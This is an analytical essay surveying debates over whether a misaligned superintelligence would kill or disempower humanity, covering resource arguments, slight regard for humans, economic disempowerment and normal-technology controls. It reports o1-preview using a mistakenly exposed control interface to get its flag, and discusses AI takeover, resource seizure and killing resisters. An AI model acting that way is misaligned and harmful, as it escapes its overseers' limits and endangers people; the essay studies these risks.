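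AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* is more hopeful about people's usefulness. It argues that ants are useless to people only because the two can't communicate, a problem people and AI systems won't have. Soares replied that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. Even without that technology, being able to communicate with an AI wouldn't reduce the amount of food people need.

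Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He argued that taking things by force has drawbacks, because people fight back, laws and norms get in the way, and other AIs may stop trusting the aggressor. Other commenters answered that a machine with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing. Barnett replied that the loss only has to be larger than the benefit, which may be tiny too.

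Yudkowsky's own figures help Barnett, because they imply that Earth's sunlight is worth less than a billionth of the machine's income. But Barnett's objection works better for farms and mines on Earth, where people can defend what they own, than for a Dyson swarm. The swarm's builder could leave Earth in the dark without attacking anyone. To deter the builder, people would need some way to threaten collectors millions of kilometres away, and under premise 1 they won't have one.

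### Would any machine want that much energy?

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his story depends on at least one superintelligence trying to use all the sunlight. If every superintelligence stopped at a few gigawatts, Earth would be safe from this danger. He gives several reasons to expect that at least one would not stop there.

One reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies have already retrained lazy systems to push harder.

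Yudkowsky's main example of such persistence is a security test of o1-preview, an early version of o1. The model had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It used the interface to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the flag. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that reinforced whatever reasoning led to correct answers.

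The test is good evidence that such training makes a model persistent, but weak evidence that it makes a model seek unlimited resources, because one flag was enough to complete the task. Companies have obvious reasons to want a system that keeps trying until it finishes a job, but it is less clear why they would want one that keeps gathering resources afterwards.

Yudkowsky also points to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. He says a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two would be no simpler to build. A commenter offered HexHex as a counterexample. HexHex plays the board game Hex, and its makers trained it only to maximise its chance of winning. Once its win is certain, it takes more moves than it needs to finish the game. Its makers tried penalising slow wins, but this either had no effect or made it play worse. So a program can play well without pressing every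 advantage, at least when its goal has an upper limit. This is only partly reassuring, because HexHex still beats its opponent.

A better argument for insatiability concerns machines with many goals. Suppose a machine's total success is $U(r)=u_1(r)+\dots+u_n(r)$, where $r$ is the energy it has and each $u_i$ is its success at one goal. If one goal is open-ended, meaning that its $u_i$ keeps rising with $r$, then $U$ keeps rising too, even if the other terms level off. With invented numbers, if each of 100 goals has a 2% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. But this calculation assumes the goals are independent. If the same training process shapes all of them and tends to give goals a ceiling, the chance could be much lower, and nobody knows how to estimate it for a superintelligence.

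Designers might instead try to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky objects that building a tireless maximiser to do the work could also count as good enough. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a lazy person who creates a hard-working servant. The objection shows only that a satisficer might build a maximiser. For a small job such as delivering a parcel, building a superhuman servant would surely be more trouble than doing the job directly. Building one makes more sense when the job is to cure cancer, which is closer to what AI companies say they want. The same page predicts that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a "surface patch", but nobody has tested this on a superintelligence.

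Even a bounded goal protects people only if the bound is low enough. An AI satisfied with the output of one nuclear power plant could leave Earth almost unchanged, but one satisfied with the resources of one solar system might well use ours. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers may sometimes be wise to give an AI what it wants when that is easy to provide, but warns that this stops being a solution once such AIs are vastly more powerful than people.

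There may also be many superintelligences, and Yudkowsky thinks one ambitious system among them would be enough to take what humans need. He says that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. Musk can't take all the sunlight, however, because other people and governments would stop him. An insatiable AI would likewise have to overpower, outbuild or persuade the other AIs. Premise 1 doesn't establish that it could, because the premise is only that it is more capable than humanity.

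### The premise of indifference

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out that an AI could have some humanlike preferences. But in "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people survive and flourish only if the AI cares about them in the right way. An AI that values something like people might edit them to suit its other preferences, much as humans bred wolves into dogs. Or it might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous kind. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, of the many ways a slight concern for people could go wrong.

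They are confident because training rewards behaviour, and they think many different sets of preferences could produce the same good behaviour while an AI is weak. Soares wrote in 2023 that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it with human values. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon. They could hardly be so confident unless they thought premise 3 was very likely true.

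The energy calculations don't support that premise. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, accept that sparing Earth would require a small sacrifice from an AI but think it might care just enough to make it.

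## The view that even slight regard for humans would spare them

Christiano made his argument in a comment under Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He didn't dispute that an AI that gave people no weight would kill them, but he complained that Soares never asked how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would give a powerful AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference about people, whether for or against them, would decide what happens to them.

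A trillionth of humanity's resources is about \$100 a year. Christiano thought most societies would pay far more than that for many things they barely care about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that built it.

He still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, would kill billions. He thought the most likely cause was a conflict between powerful AIs that take resources from people in order to win. A weak AI might also kill many people while taking over, or an AI might have a specific goal that people get in the way of, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought an AI might also kill people for resources out of pure indifference, but that this was less likely than any of the other causes.

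### What an AI would gain by killing everyone

An AI that doesn't spare humans mostly gains time. If it builds factories and power plants as fast as it can, it will wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people. To keep the Earth livable it would have to slow down, and Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If technology advances as abruptly as MIRI expects, he thought the delay might be only hours or days, which would make sparing people an even smaller sacrifice.

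For this reason he thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation were much more important than a Dyson swarm, and more plausible. Yudkowsky's calculation about sunlight concerns a machine that already has most of the solar system. Pollution and waste heat come earlier, when the machine's factories are still on Earth and every week of growth matters more to it. Christiano agreed with Soares that burning the biosphere would speed things up slightly, but called this a rounding error compared with the month.

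The other reason Soares gave for an AI to kill people was that they might build a second superintelligence. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make this danger negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving every person several superintelligent guards, which would use little energy compared with the people themselves. Soares thought it would be easier to take people apart than to build a monitoring system that clever people couldn't get around. He may be right, but Christiano's argument only requires that the guards use few resources. The argument doesn't apply to a weak AI, which can't spare the resources for reliable guards and might find killing people the easiest way to win.

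### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a way to put a number on the delay. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach, even for a ship at the speed of light. That distance is now about 16.5 billion light years, and it shrinks by about one light year per year (measured so that the expansion itself doesn't count). The volume $V$ of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius $r$, so the share of the reachable universe lost each year is

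$$\frac{\Delta V}{V}\approx\frac{3\,\Delta r}{r}=\frac{3}{16.5\times10^{9}}\approx1.8\times10^{-10}.$$

Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion. The loss from a month's delay is therefore about one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

The share lost is nearly the same for ships that travel at only a few percent of the speed of light, since they have a smaller reachable region to begin with. The calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says this model has a lot of experimental support but isn't settled science.

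Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, discusses what an AI could preserve by accepting the delay. It could keep the Earth livable, which would mean doing more of its early building in space. It could let the Earth become unlivable and keep people in shelters. Or it could scan people's brains and keep only digital copies. The table gives Greenblatt's guesses of the delay for the first two options and of the share for digital copies. It uses Ord's rate to convert those delays into shares and that share into a delay.

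| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Probably under 1 in 5 billion |
| People in shelters | Under 1 year, probably under 1 month | Probably under 1 in 60 billion |
| Digital copies of people | About 2 days | About 1 in a trillion |

The gap between shelters and copies may be smaller than this, because Greenblatt also wrote that scanning everyone would take about as long as moving them into shelters.

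These options would all take few of the AI's resources, but they would be very different for people. Greenblatt warned that an AI with an extremely small regard for humans might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. Those people would lose fields, rivers, daylight and nearly all other animals. He counted people as dead if the AI kept them only as digital copies, unless they would accept this on reflection, and he also counted them as dead if the AI stored their copies but never ran them. Soares said that most people he meets doubt that a copy would be them.

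The shelter plan sounds too quick. Greenblatt imagined that the AI would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people in, and then continue expanding. To move 8 billion people in a month, it would have to move about 270 million a day, many of them presumably against their will. However, the conclusion hardly depends on how long the move takes. If it took ten years, the AI would still lose only one part in 500 million.

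### Small shares and large numbers

Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. Even at the low end, one part in 60 billion is about 17 billion stars. An AI that valued human survival as much as a thousand extra stars would have some regard for people, but it would still kill them to gain the 17 billion.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes made this objection. Suppose $W$ is the value the AI puts on everything it could reach, $f$ is the fraction it loses by waiting, and $v$ is the value it puts on keeping people alive. It will wait only if

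$$v > fW.$$

Christiano and Greenblatt argue that sparing humans would take only a tiny fraction of the resources an AI could own. But that total is so large that even a tiny fraction of it may be worth a lot to the AI, possibly more than it values people. One reader thought that an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, was unlikely to value people in proportion to everything it could own.

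Greenblatt answered that by slight regard he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large those are. He thought this was a natural way to care about something, and one that people often show. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. But he conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare the people who were using some of it.

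In *The precipice* (2020), Ord also considers delay in proportional terms. He argues that humanity needn't rush into space because what matters is the relative loss each year, which is small. That seems sensible advice for people who want a good future, but it depends on a judgement about what to value, which an AI might not share even if it accepted every number in Ord's calculation. The regard that would save people is therefore slight only as a percentage, and has to be very strong when measured by the number of stars the AI would give up.

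### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gave probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, have already seized effectively all power. The probabilities are all guesses, and he described his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

He gave an 85% chance that such AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. This gives $0.85\times0.80=0.68$, or roughly a 70% chance that people survive the industrial expansion. He then raised the figure a little because there was perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, and because they might not want a fast expansion. His final estimate was about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large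 share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

People could also die for other reasons. Greenblatt gave a 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction, if industrial expansion doesn't, and a 4% chance that AIs cause it because they actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. Together with the 15%, this makes about 25%. If humanity survives, he expected these dangers to kill about 35% of people on average, so the expected share of people who die is

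$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51.$$

Greenblatt rounded this average share of people who die to 50%. Christiano also gave 50%, but as the chance of billions of deaths.

Estimates like these can change a lot without new evidence. One commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, lowered it to about a third after thinking a bit more, and later suggested 20%. Greenblatt doubted that disagreements of this size should change what anyone does. Even if everyone survived a takeover, people would have lost control of their future. Christiano called the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%.

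The 85% also reflects motives other than kindness. When a reader asked, Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60% of the AIs' motivation to trade and 40% to the AIs being slightly nice. By trade he meant that someone else with power might give the AI something in return for keeping people alive. This could be an alien civilisation that the AI expects to meet, or someone it never meets, if each can predict what the other would do and acts as though they had made a deal (philosophers call this acausal trade). Christiano gave the example of a civilisation that simulates AIs which wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

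Soares agreed that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he didn't think this was what people meant when they asked why an AI wouldn't just leave them alone. He also thought most versions of this scenario would involve something most people would call death. Nobody has any evidence about whether such buyers exist or what they would want. A reader who ignores them should probably be less optimistic than Greenblatt, who put the chance of slight kindness on its own at roughly 50%.

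### When slight regard is not enough

Greenblatt's 20% covers three exceptions. One is that the AI might be impatient and value resources less the later it gets them. He had in mind an AI that would lose more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. An AI that discounted the future by only 0.0012% a year would meet that condition. At 5% a year, a rate many human investors would consider normal, it would lose 0.4% by waiting a month, about 250 million times as much as Ord's figure implies. Slight regard would then not save people, who would need an AI that cared about them a great deal. Greenblatt pointed out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over, since much of the benefit comes late, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

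A race between AIs could also make a short delay a serious disadvantage. Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its own every six months (an invented figure). If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, its rival ends up 12% larger and the first AI's share of the total falls from 50% to 47%. If they are at war, it might lose everything because of the pause. Both could pause together and lose almost nothing, but each would have to rely on the other to do it. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the race matters less and people's survival depends more on the winner's goals.

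Finally, an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt observed that people and organisations are very bad at acting on priorities that are both tiny and unrelated to the rest of their work. A mining company might pay a dollar to save a rare beetle, but it won't pay anyone to find out whether the beetle is there. An AI that was reorganising a planet might be better at acting on such priorities, and it could hardly overlook the people who built it. Greenblatt thought this kind of neglect was plausible but unlikely.

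### Whether slight regard would be regard for actual people

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care about people is that people care a little about weaker creatures. He estimated that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on what such creatures want. Humans are the only example of an intelligent species, so he found it strange to be 90% sure that an AI would care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else. AI developers also train their systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for being helpful. And if an AI's preferences are a jumble of many different things, kindness is more likely to be one of them.

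The human example may be less relevant than it looks. Christiano found one objection to it compelling, which is that human kindness evolved before people were clever enough to see when it didn't benefit them. Developers can keep training an AI after it becomes very clever, and if kindness often lowers its score, the training may remove it. Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness was a real disadvantage in training, and so far developers mostly reward kindness.

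Soares replied that an AI with a weak preference about people might alter them to suit itself. This worry was behind his and Yudkowsky's comparison with wolves and dogs. People who love nature might alter it too, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Answering Greenblatt in 2025, Soares said that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted and that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them.

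He made a similar point about an AI that sincerely wanted to give people what they want. It might grant wishes, and only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. Christiano thought this made kindness sound harder than it is. When an ordinary kind person tries to help a weaker creature and sees that it clearly hates the plan, they try something else. The AI could ask people what they want, and they would tell it that they don't want to die.

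Soares answered that people might approve each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. That could well happen, but it is different from an AI killing everyone for resources. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking an AI would keep people around and warp them, though he remained confident that the outcome would be terrible. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky call the survival scenarios niche and say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

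Neither Christiano nor Soares has shown how likely an AI is to have the right kind of regard. Christiano's argument makes it hard to justify a probability close to zero, since Soares's objections show mainly that regard for people could go wrong in many ways. But it doesn't justify a probability of 85% either, and one example of a kind species is weak evidence about systems made in a completely different way.

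### Whether people would let it happen

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin objected to the picture of people dying passively as industry expands around them. He argued that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately and might defeat the AI before it became too strong. If they failed, the AI would have a reason to exterminate them, and their deaths would then be a means to its goal. For people to die only as a side effect, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to avoid a war of extermination, but too little to mind billions of deaths from pollution and heat. Levin thought this combination unlikely.

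He also argued that societies tend to hold out for a while and then collapse. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths can rise more than tenfold. He expected the same of armies, power grids and supply chains attacked by a superintelligence. Overall, he guessed there was a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

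Levin said this came to about 89% expected deaths in the event of a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. Levin's can be reproduced by counting only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and assuming that about half of them die in the middle group:

$$\frac{0.29+0.08\times0.5}{0.37}\approx0.89.$$

If he calculated it this way, he left out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt includes. Greenblatt thought such takeovers were quite possible because human coups often kill few people, and an AI gaining power gradually might avoid mass killing so as not to provoke a stronger response. Another reader objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries also need very few of their citizens.

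Levin also doubted that an AI would weigh up galaxies and months in this way. He wrote that when current AI systems defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into something like a hallucination or a malicious persona. A more powerful system with the same weakness might kill everyone even though doing so would badly damage its own goals. Since this would be a malfunction, people would not be protected by how little the AI would lose by sparing them.

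His point about resistance is convincing for boiling oceans and forced removal to shelters, because everyone would notice them. It is weaker for harm that builds up slowly, such as lead in the soil or cropland sold one field at a time.

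## The view that the danger lies in an economy of machines

Some researchers think the whole catastrophe could happen without any AI seizing power. Farmers can sell their cropland one field at a time, and the combined externalities of many legal and profitable businesses could make places unliveable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owners of 1,000 automated factories all live in the same valley as the factories. Each factory saves \$1 million a year by leaving out its filters, but its pollution does \$5 million of damage a year, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000. The owners of any one factory bear only \$5,000 of the damage it does, so they leave out the filters. When all the owners do this, each factory's owners end up \$4 million a year worse off, even though every AI has done exactly what its owners asked.

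Factories run by people create the same problem, and governments have pollution laws to deal with it. So people who hold this view also have to explain why humans would lose the power to pass or enforce such laws.

### Unintentional omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) give the fullest version of the story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They call it "unintentional omnicide", where omnicide means killing all or almost all humans, and they present it as still avoidable.

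In this scenario, language models handle business correspondence as standard in many sectors by 2026, and customers who reach a human get upset and ask for a machine. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. They are good listeners, so people befriend them, and by 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots are sentient. Many robots argue that they are, because people have trained or asked them to. Some places give certain robots the same legal rights as humans, and some ban the ownership of very intelligent robots as a form of slavery. Politicians promise to approve whatever AI systems advise, and in some countries AI systems later hold office themselves.

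In one scenario, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of both customers and voters. Share prices can then rise while people get poorer, because robots mostly make things for other robots.

In more and more regions, covering fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earns more than farming them. Food runs short. Some regions also fill with pollution that poisons people but doesn't affect machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, so the moral argument for preserving them doesn't have much effect. Some turn to violence, and machines kill them as pests. Most of the others die of hunger or other side effects within a few years of the world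 giving up agriculture.

In this story, the starvation is a side effect and nobody sets out to wipe out humanity, but killing the violent protesters is a deliberate means of keeping control.

By late 2026 only the first of these dates has arrived, and its prediction was partly right. Many companies use language models to answer customers and draft letters, though customers don't generally complain when they get a human. The prediction for 2027 looks too early. In a city of 8 million people, 2% would mean around 160,000 humanoid robots, and no city is close to that. No country gives robots legal rights like those of humans, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Late dates don't weaken the argument much, because it depends on the order of events. Legal personhood matters more, because it is how the robots come to own what they earn.

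### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) had already described a similar scenario that doesn't involve robot rights. Competing software firms sell an assistant that makes more profitable decisions than human managers do, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other, and eventually the group can operate without any outside company. Critch calls this network the production web.

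The firms in the web sell people many cheap goods. This makes them hard to challenge in court, because courts applying competition law mostly consider whether consumers are better off. The firms switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions, and even their directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are dangerous, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out.

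Critch retells the story with different actors in the roles. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Both variants end the same way because competition favours whoever produces faster. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI might not change where the economy is heading.

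Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what a powerful AI would want. This question matters less in the production web, because a firm whose AI cares about people can lose its market to a firm whose AI doesn't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual safeguards might fail. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Workers can strike, and they can spend their wages on what they want. If AI does the work, people lose both kinds of influence, even if no AI system plots against them.

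In a mild version, people stay comfortable while machines direct a growing share of the economy. In a severe one, people can't meet their basic needs in a country that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms may also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Kulveit and colleagues don't give dates or prices for any of this, but we can check how the bidding for land would go at today's prices.

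### An acre of panels and an acre of maize

A large solar farm in the United States needs about 6 acres per megawatt. Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar*, found that such plants produce between 17% and 31% of what they would if they ran at full power all year, depending on how sunny the region is. At 25%, an acre yields

$$\frac{8{,}760\ \text{hours}\times 0.25}{6\ \text{acres per MW}}=365\ \text{MWh a year}.$$

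Contracts for plants that opened in 2024 paid an average of \$29 per megawatt-hour, but buyers had typically signed them two to four years earlier. Newer contracts pay more, with a North American average of \$61.67 at the end of 2025 (PV Tech, *North American solar PPA prices climb to US\$61.67/MWh*, 2026).

*USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (DTN Progressive Farmer, 2026) reports the US Department of Agriculture's November estimate of maize yield per acre. *Higher Brazil production absorbed by domestic use* (AgUpdate) quotes the department's average farm price of \$4.60 a bushel.

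| Use of one acre | Yearly output | Price | Gross revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, 2026 crop | 179.6 bushels | \$4.60 | \$826 |
| Solar, plants opened in 2024 | 365 MWh | \$29 | \$10,585 |
| Solar, contracts signed in late 2025 | 365 MWh | \$61.67 | \$22,510 |

Solar therefore brings in 13 to 27 times as much per acre as maize, yet new solar farms take up little land compared with maize. SEIA (2026), the American solar industry's trade association, counted 34.7 gigawatts of new panels at large solar farms in 2025, 16% less than the year before. Those panels can deliver about 30 gigawatts to the grid, so they took up roughly 180,000 acres. American farmers harvested about 88 million acres of maize in 2026. Even if all of those solar farms had replaced maize, they would have covered 0.2% of that land.

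### Why farmers still grow maize

Most of the solar revenue goes to pay for the solar farm. Seel and colleagues put the cost of building one at \$1.61 per watt, or about \$268,000 an acre. Over the plant's life, its electricity costs an average of \$60 per megawatt-hour before tax credits, or \$21,900 per acre per year. At the newer contract price, this leaves only about \$600 an acre a year, and at the older price the plant loses money without a subsidy. Farmers have costs too, but gross revenue greatly overstates how attractive solar is.

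Demand for electricity is also limited. The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. Supplying that from solar would take around 12 million acres of panels, or 14% of the land planted with maize. Panels on all of that land would produce roughly as much electricity as the whole world does now. Long before that, the price would collapse, because solar farms all produce at the same time of day. In California's main power market, where solar has a 30% share, its output was worth \$18 per megawatt-hour in 2024, compared with \$32 nationally.

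Developers need permission to build and a connection to the grid, and many never get both. Seel and colleagues estimate that, if past patterns continue, only about 9% of the solar capacity now waiting for a connection will ever operate.

Finally, food gets more expensive when there is less of it, which gives farmers a reason to keep growing it. The University of Maryland's *November 2025 Grain Market Report* (2025) gives the official 2025 forecast for maize as 186 bushels an acre at \$4.00 a bushel, or \$744 an acre. The 2026 crop was about 5% smaller and the expected price was 15% higher, so an acre earned more despite yielding less. Exports and leftover stocks also affect prices, but the price would surely rise if solar farms took a large part of the crop.

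### What would change in a machine economy

The limit on demand would weaken the most. People want only so much electricity at noon, but a firm that sells computation to other machines could use far more. It could also put its computers next to the panels, so it would not need a grid connection.

The cost of building would fall if robots made and installed the panels. If the cost of solar power dropped from \$60 to \$20 per megawatt-hour while the contract price stayed at \$61.67, an acre of panels would earn about \$15,200 a year after costs. Normally other builders would enter the market and push the price of power down, but once they run short of land, they bid up the price of land instead.

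Zoning depends on a government that will uphold it. In Critch's stories, governments relax their rules to attract automated firms, and in the version he wrote with Tsimerman, people no longer have enough votes to keep those rules in place.

Rising food prices would still protect farmland, but only if hungry people could pay them. If machines bid the price of power up to \$100 per megawatt-hour while solar still cost \$60, an acre of panels would earn \$14,600 a year after costs. A person needs about 9 bushels of maize a year for bare calories, so an acre can feed about 20 people. To outbid the machines, each person would have to pay about \$730 a year on top of the cost of farming, compared with about \$41 for the same maize today.

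Most people in rich countries could afford that. For someone living on \$3 a day, it would take two-thirds of their income, and someone with no income would starve. So even if machines' demand for power were very large, it wouldn't starve everyone unless people also lost nearly all their income.

The machines would probably also fill the deserts with solar panels before building many in Iowa, because an acre in the sunniest regions yields about 80% more electricity than an acre in the least sunny.

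### Whether people would still own the machines

If people own the solar farms, the money machines pay for power goes to people, who can spend it on food. This is a serious problem for Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which the robots keep their earnings. A company that had paid for a fleet of robots would have good reason to oppose freeing them. The robots have also pledged their earnings to charity, which should feed many people, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why it doesn't.

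The production web avoids this difficulty because people still own the firms on paper. But if an AI keeps its owner happy with cheap goods and good results while using up her drinking water, it isn't doing what she wants. That looks like a failure of one company's AI, and this view was supposed to explain the danger without such a failure. In the valley with 1,000 factories, obedient machines could still ruin their owners, since no owner gains by being the only one to install filters. However, all the owners would benefit from a law requiring filters, and their AIs could tell them so and help them draft it.

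Competition would also reduce generous owners' share of the economy only slowly. Suppose half the economy belongs to owners who reinvest all their returns and half to owners who spend 5% of theirs on feeding people. By the time the first group's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the second group's has grown $10{,}000^{0.95}\approx 6{,}300$-fold, and its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 39%. Restraint would be less stable if a small lead let one firm or country take everything from the others.

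But ownership doesn't protect the many people who have no land or shares. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which displaced workers can't afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. The obvious way to meet those needs is to tax the machines and pay everyone an income.

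Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden to the state. Governments funded by taxes on workers need those workers to be productive and cooperative. A government that taxed machines and handed out the money would need its citizens much less, even though they would depend on it for food. They compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people.

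The comparison with oil-rich states is less alarming than it sounds. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Qatar's citizens have little say in government but live very well, so losing political influence need not mean becoming poor. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, even dictators have so far needed people to serve as police and soldiers, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. A government with automated police could ignore protests that would bring down a government today.

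People might also interrupt the process long before then. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Chip factories and power grids still need many human workers, and millions of people who had just lost their jobs would have the motive and the votes to slow AI's advance. A reviewer of Critch's 2021 post similarly complained that its stories assume businesses always adopt the most efficient method. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object to changes they dislike. Such delays give people time to pass laws, but they help only if people act before they lose their wages and their influence over the state.

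## The view that ordinary engineering and institutions would prevent it

In the stories about an economy of machines, people have years to pass laws but don't use the time. Some critics find this hard to believe. They expect engineers and customers to reject a dangerous machine long before it controls anything important, and regulators and courts to deal with most of what gets through.

### Trust earned in small steps

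Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case most fully in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually, over decades, and can stay in control of it without any scientific breakthrough. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

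People who hold this view answer the paperclip maximiser by starting with a simpler case, a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off, and the manufacturer would have to redesign it. They argue that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well at less important ones, so a machine this literal-minded would never be given control of a city's electricity.

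People who hold this view also expect AI to spread slowly through the physical world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers have to test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes can do serious harm. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to rebuild them around production lines. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI a continuation of past technologies.

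Narayanan and Kapoor would control the machine with ordinary safety engineering, which doesn't require it to share human values. One such method is "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. In the invented city with the delivery vans, the AI would then control the vans but not the hospitals' power supply. A circuit breaker, which stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit, could put the traffic lights back on their old timetable as soon as ambulances started arriving late. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this sort of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

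People who hold this view would see the valley with 1,000 polluting factories as a familiar problem. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, because other people suffered the harm. Regulation made the companies pay for it, and they stopped competing this way. But proponents concede that regulation has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove which product caused which harm and regulators have been slow to act. Lead that builds up downstream of several hundred smelters looks more like the social media case than like a car crash, where the cause is easier to identify.

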